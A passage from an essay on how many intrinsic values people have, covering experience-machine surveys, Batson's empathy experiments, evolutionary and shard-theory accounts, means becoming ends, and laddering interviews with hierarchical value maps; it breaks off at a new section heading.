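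Weijers also asked people what would be best for themselves, or for Boris, and told them to ignore everyone else. A mother could answer that the machine would be best for her and still refuse to leave her children. Her answer would count as choosing the machine, even though she values her children's lives as well as her own pleasure.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) argued that Weijers had made the machine life so much more enjoyable that even people who valued reality might choose it. When Cosker-Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. But Cosker-Rowland had checked the written explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

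This version also has the problem that people give up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who suspects that reality might matter can choose it just in case, so the 90% figure does not measure how much people care about it. But psychological hedonism implies that reality in itself has no weight in people's choices, and a person who wanted only pleasure would have no reason to choose reality just in case.

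Other surveys have repeated Nozick's result with different groups. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71% of people refused the machine, but that 53% would accept a pill that gave them the pleasure without replacing the world around them. In PhilPeople's 2020 survey of 1,642 philosophers (*Survey Results*), 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. Philosophers may not be better judges than anyone else, since Guido Löhr (2018) found that philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario about as often as other people did.

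The experiments suggest that people care a great deal about pleasure and will often give up contact with reality for enough of it. They also suggest that many people care about something besides pleasure, although it is unclear whether that is reality, their relationships or the life they are used to.

### Whether people help for someone else's sake

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson argues that people who feel empathic concern, meaning sympathy for someone in need, can care about that person's welfare as an ultimate goal. If he is right, psychological hedonism is false.

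Heroic acts alone cannot settle the question. Batson and Shaw (1991) note that a man who gives up his place in a rescue craft may want to avoid guilt, hope for a reward in heaven, or not realise that he will die. Batson therefore needed a situation in which selfish and unselfish helpers would behave differently.

His solution, as In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, was to vary how easily people could walk away. If people help to relieve their own distress at seeing someone suffer, they should help less when they can easily leave. If they help to end the other person's suffering, an easy escape should make no difference, because leaving wouldn't end it.

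In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 women students watch a woman called Elaine receive what looked like painful electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on videotape. Some students expected to watch only two of her ten trials, which made escape easy, while others expected to watch them all. The researchers also varied empathy by describing Elaine's interests and values as similar to the student's own or different from them. They then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. The percentages who agreed were:

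| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The students with little empathy behaved as hedonism would predict, since most of them left when they could. Nearly all the others offered to take the shocks, even when they could have gone home. Each group had only 11 students, but more than half a dozen experiments have used this design and found the same pattern.

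However, leaving the room may not have let students escape their distress, because a sympathetic student might expect to keep worrying about Elaine all evening and take the shocks to avoid that. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget about the person in need. Those who felt strong empathy were still willing to help, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to escape a painful memory.

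The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so their help is not truly selfless. This seriously challenges Batson's claim about altruism, but it does little to support hedonism. Even if a woman regards her brother as part of herself, wanting him to recover is different from wanting a pleasant feeling.

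Batson and others also tested whether sympathetic people help to avoid guilt, win approval or cheer themselves up, and mostly found that these motives could not explain the results. A hedonist can always suggest another hidden benefit. According to the encyclopedia's article on hedonism, it would be very hard to design an experiment that fully separates ultimate desires from instrumental ones. Still, each failed explanation makes it less likely that every helper is seeking her own pleasure.

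### The argument from evolution

People who assume that natural selection must have made everyone selfish are confusing two meanings of "altruism". Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces an organism's own reproductive success and increases another's, which even an organism without a mind can do. In the psychological sense, an altruist cares about others for their own sake. A mother who loves her children in this way usually increases her own reproductive success by caring for them.

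Sober and Wilson argue that evolution probably gave parents this kind of love. They compare two imaginary parents whose child is in danger. The hedonistic parent helps only if she feels distress at the danger and believes that helping the child will relieve it. The other parent also feels distress, but she wants the child to be safe for its own sake too, so she has two separate motives to act.

Suppose each step works 95% of the time. The hedonistic parent needs both steps to work, so she helps in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of emergencies. The other parent fails only if both that two-step route and her direct concern for the child fail, which happens in about 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cases, so she helps about 99.5% of the time. Natural selection should favour her, provided that direct concern for the child could have arisen and did not take many more resources to maintain.

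The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the hedonistic parent's second step need not be so unreliable. Evolution could have given parents an unshakeable belief that helping their child relieves their own distress. A second source of distress, such as guilt, could serve as a backup. Pain reliably makes people pull their hands out of fires, so evolution can use feelings to produce urgent behaviour.

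These replies show that evolution could have produced hedonists, so Sober and Wilson's argument is suggestive but not a proof. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that parents value their children's welfare for its own sake, because it relies on the genes that parents and children share.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) add that learning through rewards can produce new ultimate desires. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want her friends to be happy even when nobody will praise her. Piccinini and Schulz think her concern has a selfish origin but still count it as a form of altruism. So even if a hedonist shows that a desire began with pleasure, the person may now want something other than pleasure.

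### Flourishing as a single value

Aristotle also thought that people have one highest end, which he called *eudaimonia*. Translators render it as "happiness" or "flourishing", and it means living and doing well over a whole life. He noted that everyone agrees on the name but that people disagree about what it consists of. He considered pleasure good, but neither the highest end nor the only good.

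The view that people value only flourishing for itself avoids many of the objections to hedonism. A person in the experience machine might feel great pleasure without flourishing, because she has no real friends and has not actually written a novel. So someone who refuses the machine, or who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake, could still have flourishing as her only intrinsic value.

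*Rock bottom terminal value*, a post on an internet forum, takes this idea further. It argues that all of a person's values lead to happiness or flourishing, including those of a mother who dies to save her son. She will not be there to enjoy the result, but she thinks a world in which he lives is a more flourishing one. "Flourishing" here means whatever outcome she thinks best, so nobody could fail to value it above everything else, and Feinberg's objection applies again. A commenter on the post suggests that flourishing is a "basket of goods", which would make it a name for many values.

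Scholars disagree about what Aristotle meant by flourishing. Some think he meant mainly philosophical contemplation, as the best thing a person can do. Others think he meant a whole made up of many activities, each worth doing for its own sake. J. L. Ackrill, who defended the second reading, compared flourishing to a holiday. Playing golf can be part of a good holiday, but it isn't a means of producing a separate thing called a holiday.

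If flourishing is a whole of that kind, a person can value both it and its parts for their own sake. Suppose a woman's idea of a good life includes her marriage, her research and her garden. If she lost the garden but her research went unusually well, she might judge her life just as good overall and still miss the garden. That would suggest she valued the garden for itself, and not merely as a replaceable source of flourishing. She has one intrinsic value if only the whole life counts, and at least four if its parts count too.

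The word "flourishing" also explains very little about her. To predict whether she would accept a job in another city, someone would need to know about the marriage, the research and the garden, and how much she cares about each. Flourishing differs in this way from pleasure, which would at least be the same kind of thing in every life.

People who say that they only want to be happy could mean that they want a feeling or that they want a good life. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) reports experiments in which participants read about people who took part in socially accepted mistreatment of outsiders. Taking part made most participants much less willing to say that the person had a good life, but no less willing to call him happy. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports later studies in which judgements about whether someone is "happy" or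 "doing well" depended far more on the person's state of mind than on his circumstances. Someone who gives happiness as her final answer may therefore mean a feeling, but an interviewer would have to ask whether she would be content with the feeling alone.

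## Whether people have few intrinsic values or many

Counting a person's intrinsic values requires first deciding where one value stops and the next begins. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* reproduces the American philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, justice, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

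The list has 18 groups, separated by semicolons. One group contains affection, love, friendship and cooperation, and counting every such item separately gives nearly 40. The whole list could also fit under five broad headings: staying safe and well, feeling good, knowledge and beauty, relations with other people, and running one's own life.

These totals differ only in how finely the reader divides values. Frankena pooled what many people and cultures seem to value, so none of the totals is the number of values that any one person has. A hermit, for example, might care about only four of the 18 groups.

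### When a count is more than a choice of labels

One sign that two names refer to different values is that a person can have enough of one thing and still want the other. Psychologists treat drives similarly. According to *General Principles of Motivation*, a textbook chapter, a drive varies over time if an animal will work harder or put up with more discomfort to reach its goal at some times than at others. A man who spent the weekend with friends may make no effort to see them on Monday but still get up early to paint.

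There are two other signs that a person values two things separately: more of one does not make up for a lack of the other, and the person will give up different amounts to get them. Suppose Ruth says she values being loved and being trusted. To find out whether these are two values or one, "relationships", someone could rate each from 0 to 10, as L and T, and offer her a choice of two places to live. In the hill village, her family adores her but nobody relies on her. In the port, she has a moderate amount of both.

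| | L | T | L + T | √L + √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill village | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 |
| Port | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 |

If Ruth cares only about the total, her utility is L + T and she has no preference between the hill village and the port. If love and trust matter to her separately, and each extra unit matters less than the one before, her utility might be √L + √T, and she prefers the port. In the hill village, one more unit of trust would then add √2 − √1, or about 0.41, while one more unit of love would add √10 − √9, or about 0.16. She would give up about two and a half times as many free evenings for the trust as for the love, if each evening is worth the same to her. If she cared only about the total, she would give up the same number for either.

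If Ruth preferred the port, that would be evidence that "relationships" is too coarse a label for her, but not that she values love or trust for its own sake. Suppose she wants only pleasure, and love and trust each please her with diminishing returns. Then √L + √T measures her pleasure, and she makes the same choices. To tell these cases apart, the questioner also has to hold her pleasure constant, for example by asking whether she would mind if people only pretended to trust her and she never found out.

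The tests can also give a count that is too high or too low. Someone too full for more potatoes may still want pudding, but few people would call potatoes and pudding two of his values. A father may always be willing to trade an hour of one son's happiness for an hour of the other's, which makes the two perfect substitutes, but he still values each son's happiness for its own sake.

So there is probably no single correct number of intrinsic values. The most useful list is the shortest one that still predicts what the person will choose, and for Ruth that means at least two labels. A label also explains nothing if it doesn't help predict choices. For example, attributing Ruth's love of company to her "need for relationships" only renames it. *It's bigger on the inside* (2025) criticizes many of the motives psychologists name as "black boxes" and proposes replacing them with accounts of the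 underlying mechanisms.

Counting instrumental values can also easily produce a large number. Heylighen (2026) observes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the number of values relevant to a decision grows without limit as people reflect on it. A shopper choosing a suitcase may consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and bulk, and whether she wants to support the seller. But Heylighen counts any systematic preference as a value, and the shopper probably wants a light suitcase only because she has to carry it. A more serious problem for measuring trade-offs, which he also raises, is that people may agree that sustainability matters more than safety without knowing whether it matters one and a half times as much or three times, and the two values may not simply add up.

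### The case for many

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that evolution gave people many separate drives. Natural selection favours whatever genes leave the most copies of themselves. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes would eat because it knew that starving would prevent this, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. People are plainly not like that, and Yudkowsky's explanation is historical:

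- For millions of years animals learned from rewards, before any of them could reason about distant consequences.
- No animal could work out that eating sugary food in autumn would help it to have offspring the next summer, so evolution produced brains that found sugar rewarding.
- Other rewards became attached to sex, allies, helping siblings and discovering things, all of which tended to help animals reproduce.
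- When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the brain around a single goal would have been a far bigger change.

Yudkowsky describes the result of evolution as "a thousand shards of desire". Contraception is good evidence for part of this, since people who use it don't want sex as a means to having children. But "a thousand" is a figure of speech, and the argument doesn't show how many intrinsic values people have. A hedonist could also accept this evolutionary history and say that evolution gave pleasure many causes, while people want only the pleasure. The argument rules out reproduction as everyone's single end, but the case against pleasure as that end has to rest on other evidence, such as Batson's experiments on empathy.

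Heylighen gives a similar account using what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", which are mechanisms inside an organism that do the work of natural selection in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution kept adding selectors to make up for the errors of older ones, and Heylighen argues that they never combine into a single measure of value. However, his examples include the immune system and the sense of balance, which everyone needs but hardly anyone values for their own sake. Having many selectors therefore does not imply having as many intrinsic values.

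Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis is that no short description could capture what people care about. He developed it while asking how someone could program an AI to do the right thing without further human guidance. One of his reasons is that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so if human values resemble a long string, they probably have no simple summary. This is weak evidence, because the calculation is about strings picked at random, and things that look complicated can come from fairly simple rules, as snowflakes do.

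His better evidence comes from trying to spell out a single value. Suppose you ask a machine to create worthwhile happiness. It suggests filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. You explain that you meant people, and it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person living in a simulation. You object that her relationships should be real, and it asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds something that your earlier answers did not imply, so "happiness" covers a long list of conditions.

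Even so, the complexity of a person's values is different from their number. A man who wanted only to restore a particular cathedral exactly as it was in 1400 would have a single intrinsic value, though describing it would take volumes.

Yudkowsky's argument about freedom is more directly relevant to how many intrinsic values people have. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so someone who cared only about happiness would often promote freedom. But with unlimited power, that person could get far more happiness by keeping huge numbers of brains in bliss, with no freedom at all. Anyone who recoils from this cares about something besides happiness. Values that usually increase together can conflict when someone pursues one of them hard enough.

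The same reasoning works on a smaller scale. When a person says she wants A only as a means to B, a questioner can look for some C that would achieve B better. For example, a man might say he is honest only because it keeps his friends. He can imagine a lie that would certainly keep them better, and if he would still rather tell the truth, he values honesty as more than a means to keeping friends. His answer has the same weakness as answers about the experience machine, since he may not really believe that the lie would keep his friends.

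This also suggests why both sides can find support in everyday life. Freedom and happiness mostly rise and fall together, so a short list of values may be enough to predict nearly everything a person does in an ordinary year, even if predicting her choices in extreme circumstances might take a much longer one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and AI, doubts that complicated drives imply complicated values. Dai gets bored, for example, but sees no clear reason to turn boredom into a preference, and sometimes wishes to be bored less easily. A future without challenges seems unattractive to Dai, who suspects on reflection that this is mostly a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, a poor basis for a value. Someone who kept reflecting this way might discard most of what evolution gave them and keep a few simple values.

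One reply is that many desires give people a reason to keep them. A person who loves variety will count its loss as a reason against simplifying her values, so she may never give up that love. Two people with the same drives could therefore end up with different numbers of values, depending on how much each liked simplicity to begin with.

Dai asks what people would value after reflection, but the point about boredom also applies to what they value now. According to Tenen, a person values only what she sees reasons to seek or protect. Someone who regards her boredom as a nuisance has a drive towards novelty without valuing novelty, so she could have more drives than intrinsic values.

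### The case for few

A dog does not have to learn to like food, but it can learn to get excited by the sound of a tin opener. Psychologists call food a primary reward and the sound a secondary reward, because the sound gets its appeal from the food. If people learn in the same way, thousands of their learned concerns might all trace back to a handful of inborn rewards.

Primary rewards are harder to identify than they seem. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that food and drink are reinforcing because of signals from inside the body, after swallowing, about energy, nutrients and water. Earlier signals help animals learn and plan but do not sustain the behaviour. On this view, even a delicious taste could be a secondary reward that stands in for the later signals. But a person can still intrinsically value a reward that is secondary in the theory of learning.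 A gourmet, for example, may value the taste of truffles for its own sake without caring about the signals from her gut.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed account of how inborn drives lead to learned concerns. As Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience over a lifetime, and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. When a child first eats a mango, these circuits respond to the taste. Her learning subsystem then comes to predict that response, so the thought of a mango attracts her, and soon so does a plan to get one.

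In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice to a set of innate social reactions and drives. If that set is small, it would replace much of Frankena's list with something shorter. But nobody yet knows what is in it. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes says that the top priority of neuroscience and psychology should be to find out exactly what the innate drives are and how they work. The Asterisk article suggests that evolution probably built many highly specific "cost functions" into the brain, each training a different part of the cortex. If so, even the innate set may be long.

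Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (2022) proposed a similar account called shard theory. They think values are "shards", influences on people's decisions that past rewards created and particular situations activate. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice. She learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to keep track of where it might be. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, applies the idea to friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out her friends.

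In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope added that people's values affect which plans they think of as well as which they prefer. Someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her to safety. Because he cares whether she lives, he does not think of an explosion that throws her body out of the building, so that plan is never among the ones he compares. If Pope is right, a list of values based only on people's choices between options will be too short.

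*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that values are mainly verbal concepts, which people learn largely through language and come to associate with basic rewards. Its author calls this speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong. If the proposal is roughly right, a few inborn rewards could support almost as many values as a language has words for good and bad things.

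Even if all learned concerns grow out of a few drives, they are not necessarily instrumental. The brother in Yudkowsky's example would give up on penicillin if he came to think it was harmful. But suppose a woman learns that her friendships grew out of an inborn response to smiling faces. This gives her no reason to drop her friends, because she was not using them to get smiles. If one of them had a stroke and could no longer smile, she would probably still visit him. Her affection might fade over the years if nothing rewarded it, but that is different from giving up a means because she learned it doesn't work.

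The case that people have few intrinsic values is much stronger as a claim about where their values come from than as a claim about how many they have. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* describes a distinction psychologists often make between motives or needs, which set behaviour going, and goals or values, which give it direction. Under that distinction, a person could easily have many more values than needs.

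### How means become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described how a person can acquire a new intrinsic value. People first want money only for what it will buy, he wrote, but many come to want it for itself, and the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it. Mill thought that someone who at first behaves well because it brings pleasure or protects him from pain may likewise come to value being good for its own sake.

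Mill was a hedonist, so it was awkward for him that people seem to value money and virtue for their own sake. He replied that these become parts of a person's happiness, and that happiness is still the only thing people ultimately desire. But if money is part of a miser's happiness and not a means to it, then the miser values money for its own sake. Mill is using the one word "happiness" to cover a growing number of things that people value intrinsically.

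The American psychologist Gordon Allport made this kind of change central to his account of adult personality. He introduced the term "functional autonomy" in 1937 for a motive that began as a means and persists after its original purpose has gone. In one of his examples, a man learns to love the sea because he earns his living as a sailor, and he still longs for it after becoming a rich banker. In another, a craftsman keeps doing careful work even though careless work would now pay just as well.

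These examples are persuasive only if nothing else explains them. The banker may want to escape his office, or to feel young again, and the craftsman may be protecting his reputation. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) interpret such cases without assuming a hidden benefit. They treat excellence as a goal and reject the view that people do everything as a means to some separate reward, usually pleasure.

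Habit is another possible explanation. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, even though he knows that builders have closed it. They write that in most modern accounts, the setting triggers such behaviour directly, with no goal involved. Other psychologists think that a habit that outlives its purpose has usually become attached to a different goal. Under either account, the professor doesn't miss the door, whereas Allport's banker misses the sea even when he is nowhere near it. Missing the sea is much better evidence that he values it than a habit would be.

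More recent psychologists have tried to produce such changes in the laboratory. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, define intrinsic motivation as "means-ends fusion", in which a person experiences an activity and its goal as a single thing. Fusion comes in degrees. Someone who strolls in the park for pleasure would find it odd to be asked what the stroll was for, but a commuter crossing the same park has a ready answer. Kruglanski and colleagues list four things that bring an activity and its goal together:

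- The person has often experienced them together.
- The activity serves that goal and no other, and no other activity serves it as well.
- The activity resembles the goal.
- The goal arrives during the activity or soon afterwards.

Fishbach and Woolley review the evidence in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*. In one of their own experiments, they paid people to read an extract from a book. Some expected the money immediately and others in a month. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the extract more, and more of them chose to keep reading when they had free time. On repetition, they cite research in which pigeons that had learned to peck for food became visibly excited while pecking, as if they valued the pecking itself.

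Adding a second goal can have the opposite effect. In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper and colleagues offered children who liked drawing a "Good Player Award" for doing it. When the award was no longer offered, these children drew much less than before. In another study, children aged three to five ate fewer carrots after hearing that carrots would help them read or count. College students took almost 30% less of a turnip dish when its label advertised health instead of a honey and balsamic glaze.

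But a second goal does not always weaken the first. Firefighters who enjoyed their work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that extra reasons do harm when they change what the activity means to the person, and can help when the activity would not otherwise seem worthwhile.

These experiments are weaker evidence about intrinsic values than the word "intrinsic" suggests. They mostly measure whether people enjoy an activity, feel absorbed in it or continue when they could stop, and people can enjoy things they do not value. The readers who continued in their free time come closest to valuing reading for itself, but they probably read for only minutes more, while Allport's banker had loved the sea for years. The experiments make it plausible that means can start to feel like ends, and they identify some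 of the conditions for this, but they do not show that a lasting intrinsic value results.

If means do become ends, however, a person can acquire new intrinsic values over an ordinary life. She might come to value money, the sea or careful work for their own sake, and there is no obvious limit to how many such values she could acquire. This is a problem for any theory that gives each person a small, fixed set of ultimate goals, as Connection Theory does.

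A defender of a fixed core could say that the miser still wants money for security, and sometimes that will be true. We could check by guaranteeing his security in some other way and seeing whether he stops hoarding. If he doesn't, and the defender keeps proposing new hidden wishes to explain why, Feinberg's objection to hedonism applies here too. The defender could instead say that the miser's inborn drives haven't changed. That may be true, but then the fixed core consists of drives, not of the things he values for their own sake.

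### Few, shared and fixed

People who say that human beings have a small set of intrinsic values may mean any of three claims:

- Each person has few.
- Everyone has the same ones.
- They stay the same throughout life.

People's values may be few, shared or fixed for life, and no two of these properties imply the third. In one imaginary town, everyone values all 18 groups on Frankena's list from childhood to death, so their values are shared and fixed, but there are many of them. In a second town, each person has two lifelong values, but these aren't shared. One woman values music and her garden, while her neighbour values God and his family's land. In a third, all the children value only play and comfort, and all the adults value only work and family, so people of the same age share the same few values, but nobody keeps them for life.

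Different evidence bears on each claim. A common evolutionary history suggests that people share many of their drives, but not that those drives are few. Functional autonomy is mainly evidence against the claim that values are fixed. It also makes it less likely that everyone has the same values, since only people who have been to sea are likely to come to miss it as Allport's banker does. With their short lists, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Steven Reiss try to find categories that apply to everyone. Even if they succeed, two people can care about quite different things within the same category.

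Whether a person's values look few, shared and fixed depends on how broadly we define each one. Suppose a woman cares most about three school friends at twenty and about her grandchildren at sixty. If "love" is one value, she has had a single value for forty years and shares it with nearly everyone. If each person she loves counts as a separate value, she has had many, they have changed almost completely, and hardly anyone else has the same ones. The broad label leaves out whom she loves, so someone who knew only that she valued love could not predict that the birth of another grandchild would not make up for the death of an old friend.

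## How repeated "why" questions are used to find values

Laddering is an interview method for finding out what a particular person cares about. The interviewer starts from a concrete preference and repeatedly asks why it matters, until the person has no further answer. Hume's questions to the man who exercises follow the same pattern, but Hume wrote the answers himself.

### From psychotherapy to snack chips

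The American psychologist George Kelly argued in 1955 that people make sense of the world through contrasts, such as tall versus short, which he called "personal constructs". Each construct has two poles and applies only to some things. For example, people and buildings can be tall, but the weather can't. To find out which constructs someone used, Kelly asked how two of three items were alike and how they differed from the third.

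Dennis Hinkle developed this method in a 1965 doctoral thesis at Ohio State University. According to *Laddering*, in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, he thought that a construct's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it, and that people would be slowest to change their most abstract constructs. To find these, he asked people why they preferred one pole of a construct to the other, then asked the same question about each answer. Bannister and Mair named the method "laddering" in 1968.

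Korenini's *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* gives an example about jobs. Someone prefers wide expertise to narrow expertise because it would make him hard to replace, and he wants to be hard to replace because he prefers financial stability to insecurity.

The opposite pole can change what an answer means. The encyclopaedia describes a 1997 study in which Stojnov and colleagues laddered the contrast between war and peace. They found that Serbs saw being slaughtered as the only alternative to going to war, a fear that would not have appeared if the researchers had recorded only the preferred poles.

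Hinkle was looking for constructs that people would be reluctant to change, and these need not be intrinsic values. A person may refuse for decades to give up financial stability but want it only for what it protects them from.

Therapists used laddering first, and market researchers took it up in the 1980s. In Jonathan Gutman's means-end theory (1982), people's reasons for choosing a product fall into three levels: the product's attributes, the consequences of using it, and the personal values that make those consequences matter. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) is a manual that most later studies have roughly followed. Researchers have used the method to study airlines, beef, recycling, weight loss and the public's view of Bill Clinton.

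The manual's opening example comes from a woman in a study of salty snacks:

flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

Reynolds and Gutman class the first two items as attributes, the next three as consequences and self-esteem as a value.

### The interview

The interviewer begins with a difference between products that the respondent herself notices. The interviewer can elicit it through Kelly's comparison of three items, or by asking why she prefers her favourite brand to her second favourite. Naming an occasion often helps. When researchers asked people to compare fast-food restaurants in general, they mostly got obvious answers, such as hamburgers versus chicken, and further questions revealed little more. The researchers learned more when they described a situation, such as a mother stopping for lunch with her children on the way home from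 the shops.

Most people can name only 10 to 12 differences within one type of product. The interviewer chooses which of these to pursue, or asks the respondent to rate their importance and pursues the highest-rated. For each one, the interviewer asks which side of the difference the respondent prefers and then "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question for each new answer. A session usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest produce no more than one.

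People often have no ready answer to a "why" question. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen without the thing, or why the person doesn't choose the opposite. In one of their interviews, a shopper always bought wine coolers (light drinks made with wine) in 12-ounce bottles and said it was habit. The interviewer asked why the shopper didn't buy the 16-ounce size. The shopper replied that a larger bottle got warm before it was empty, and that throwing the rest away wasted money from the family budget, which the shopper was responsible for. The interviewer recorded "responsibility to family" as the value.

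An equally persistent interviewer could probably elicit a ladder from Gosling's traveller, who wants breakfast only because he always has it. The shopper may have first chosen the small bottle to save money and then kept buying it out of habit, or may have thought of that reason only during the interview.

The manual's treatment of enjoyment is a bigger problem for anyone looking for intrinsic values. A man said he liked a full-bodied drink after work, and when the interviewer asked why, he said he just enjoyed it. The interviewer treated this as a block and asked what he would drink instead. He said light beer, but added that he found beer hard to stop drinking and would fall asleep before he could talk to his wife. His ladder therefore runs from "full-bodied taste" to "good family life".

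But Hume thought chains of reasons end in pleasure, so "I just enjoy it" may have been the man's true final answer. His marriage explains why he chooses wine coolers over beer, but not why he likes a full-bodied taste. The ladder treats these two preferences as one and leaves out the enjoyment.

The questions also become more personal as they go on, and people may fall silent, talk around the subject or criticize the interview. Interviewers most often respond by leaving the topic and returning to it later. They can also reveal something personal about themselves, usually invented, but Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option.

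Interviewers can also ask about other people's motives. One respondent could say only that wine coolers were nice to drink at a friend's parties, so the interviewer asked why the friend served them. The respondent guessed that the friend wanted to impress guests with an expensive drink, probably because of self-esteem. The manual puts "self-esteem" at the top of this ladder, although the respondent was guessing at someone else's motive.

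### From ladders to a value map

Market researchers want to know about groups of customers, so they combine many people's ladders. They first give the same code to answers that mean roughly the same thing. In the manual's example, the code "avoid negatives of alcohol" covers not getting too drunk, not getting too tired and not saying dumb things.

The researchers then count how often each code leads to each of the others. A link is direct if one answer came straight after the other, and indirect if other answers came in between. They choose a cutoff, usually three to five mentions for a sample of 50 to 60 people, and draw only the links that reach it in a diagram called a "hierarchical value map".

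Here are four invented ladders from people explaining why they prefer a certain kind of exercise:

- Ann: cycling → fitness → family
- Ben: cycling → fitness → self-respect
- Cara: swimming → fitness → independence
- Dev: walking → fitness → independence

Counting the links gives this table, in which each row leads to the columns:

| | Fitness | Family | Self-respect | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
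| Cycling | 2 direct | 1 indirect | 1 indirect | none |
| Swimming | 1 direct | none | none | 1 indirect |
| Walking | 1 direct | none | none | 1 indirect |
| Fitness | none | 1 direct | 1 direct | 2 direct |

With a cutoff of two direct mentions, only "cycling → fitness" and "fitness → independence" remain. The map therefore shows "cycling → fitness → independence", a chain that none of the four people gave. Both cyclists had other reasons, and their values are missing from the map. The table does give a reason to doubt the chain, because cycling never leads to independence, even indirectly. Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain on the map need not match anyone's ladder, and they use the indirect links to judge how strong it is.

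How the analyst codes the answers affects the map as much as the cutoff does. Suppose Cara's actual words were "living in my own home" and Dev's were "not being a burden". If the analyst coded these answers separately, no value would reach the cutoff and the map would end at fitness.

A value map is poor evidence of what any one person values for its own sake. Individual ladders are better evidence, but they don't show how common each value is.

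### How much depends on the researcher

Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, tested how much the counting rule matters. They interviewed 31 banana farmers in Uganda about where they would get planting material, then coded the answers into 88 different ideas, including 25 personal values, and 420 different direct links. Of these links, 47% came up only once, so any readable map had to leave most of them out.

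Two maps were drawn from the same interviews with farmers. One was based on the total number of times a link was mentioned, including repeats by the same farmer, and the other on the number of farmers who mentioned it. The cutoffs were set at six mentions and four farmers so that the maps would show almost the same number of links (53 and 51). But the map based on mentions showed 15 of the 25 values (60%), while the map based on farmers showed only 6 (24%).

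Counting mentions favours values that a few people bring up repeatedly, because one farmer's ladders often converge. If he prefers a supplier for three reasons that all lead to the same value, he may repeat the last few links three times. Kilwinger and van Dam found that computer programs for laddering use different rules, and that most published studies don't state which rule they used.

The map based on farmers shows only six of the 25 values found in the group's answers, because the counting rule and the cutoff removed the other 19. Short lists of values from laddering studies are therefore weak evidence that people have few values. The total of 25 also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers.

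Two researchers coded the farmers' answers independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion and by rereading the interviews. Another pair might agree on different codes. Kilwinger and van Dam call the existing guidelines for coding "notoriously vague". When they combined "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type", the map now showed that farmers linked the type of banana to disease resistance, but no longer showed that they preferred traditional bananas for their taste and improved ones for their big bunches.

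A value can also be missing from a ladder because the person lacks a belief that links it to the choice. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who prefer to use little pesticide. Both groups say that it saves money, but only one mentions health. The other group may care just as much about health but not know that pesticides can harm it. In Yudkowsky's model of choice, the two groups could have the same utilities but different probabilities.

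Researchers can also use "hard" laddering, typically a questionnaire, which makes people follow one ladder at a time and give a more abstract answer at each step. In a "soft" interview, a respondent can give several reasons for the same preference, and the interviewer follows up each one. RTB's *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, written for agricultural researchers, recommends about 40 soft interviews for a study. According to the guide, hard laddering can handle larger samples but captures fewer of the farmers' own categories. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to discover values the researcher hasn't thought of.

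### Whether the interview creates the order it finds

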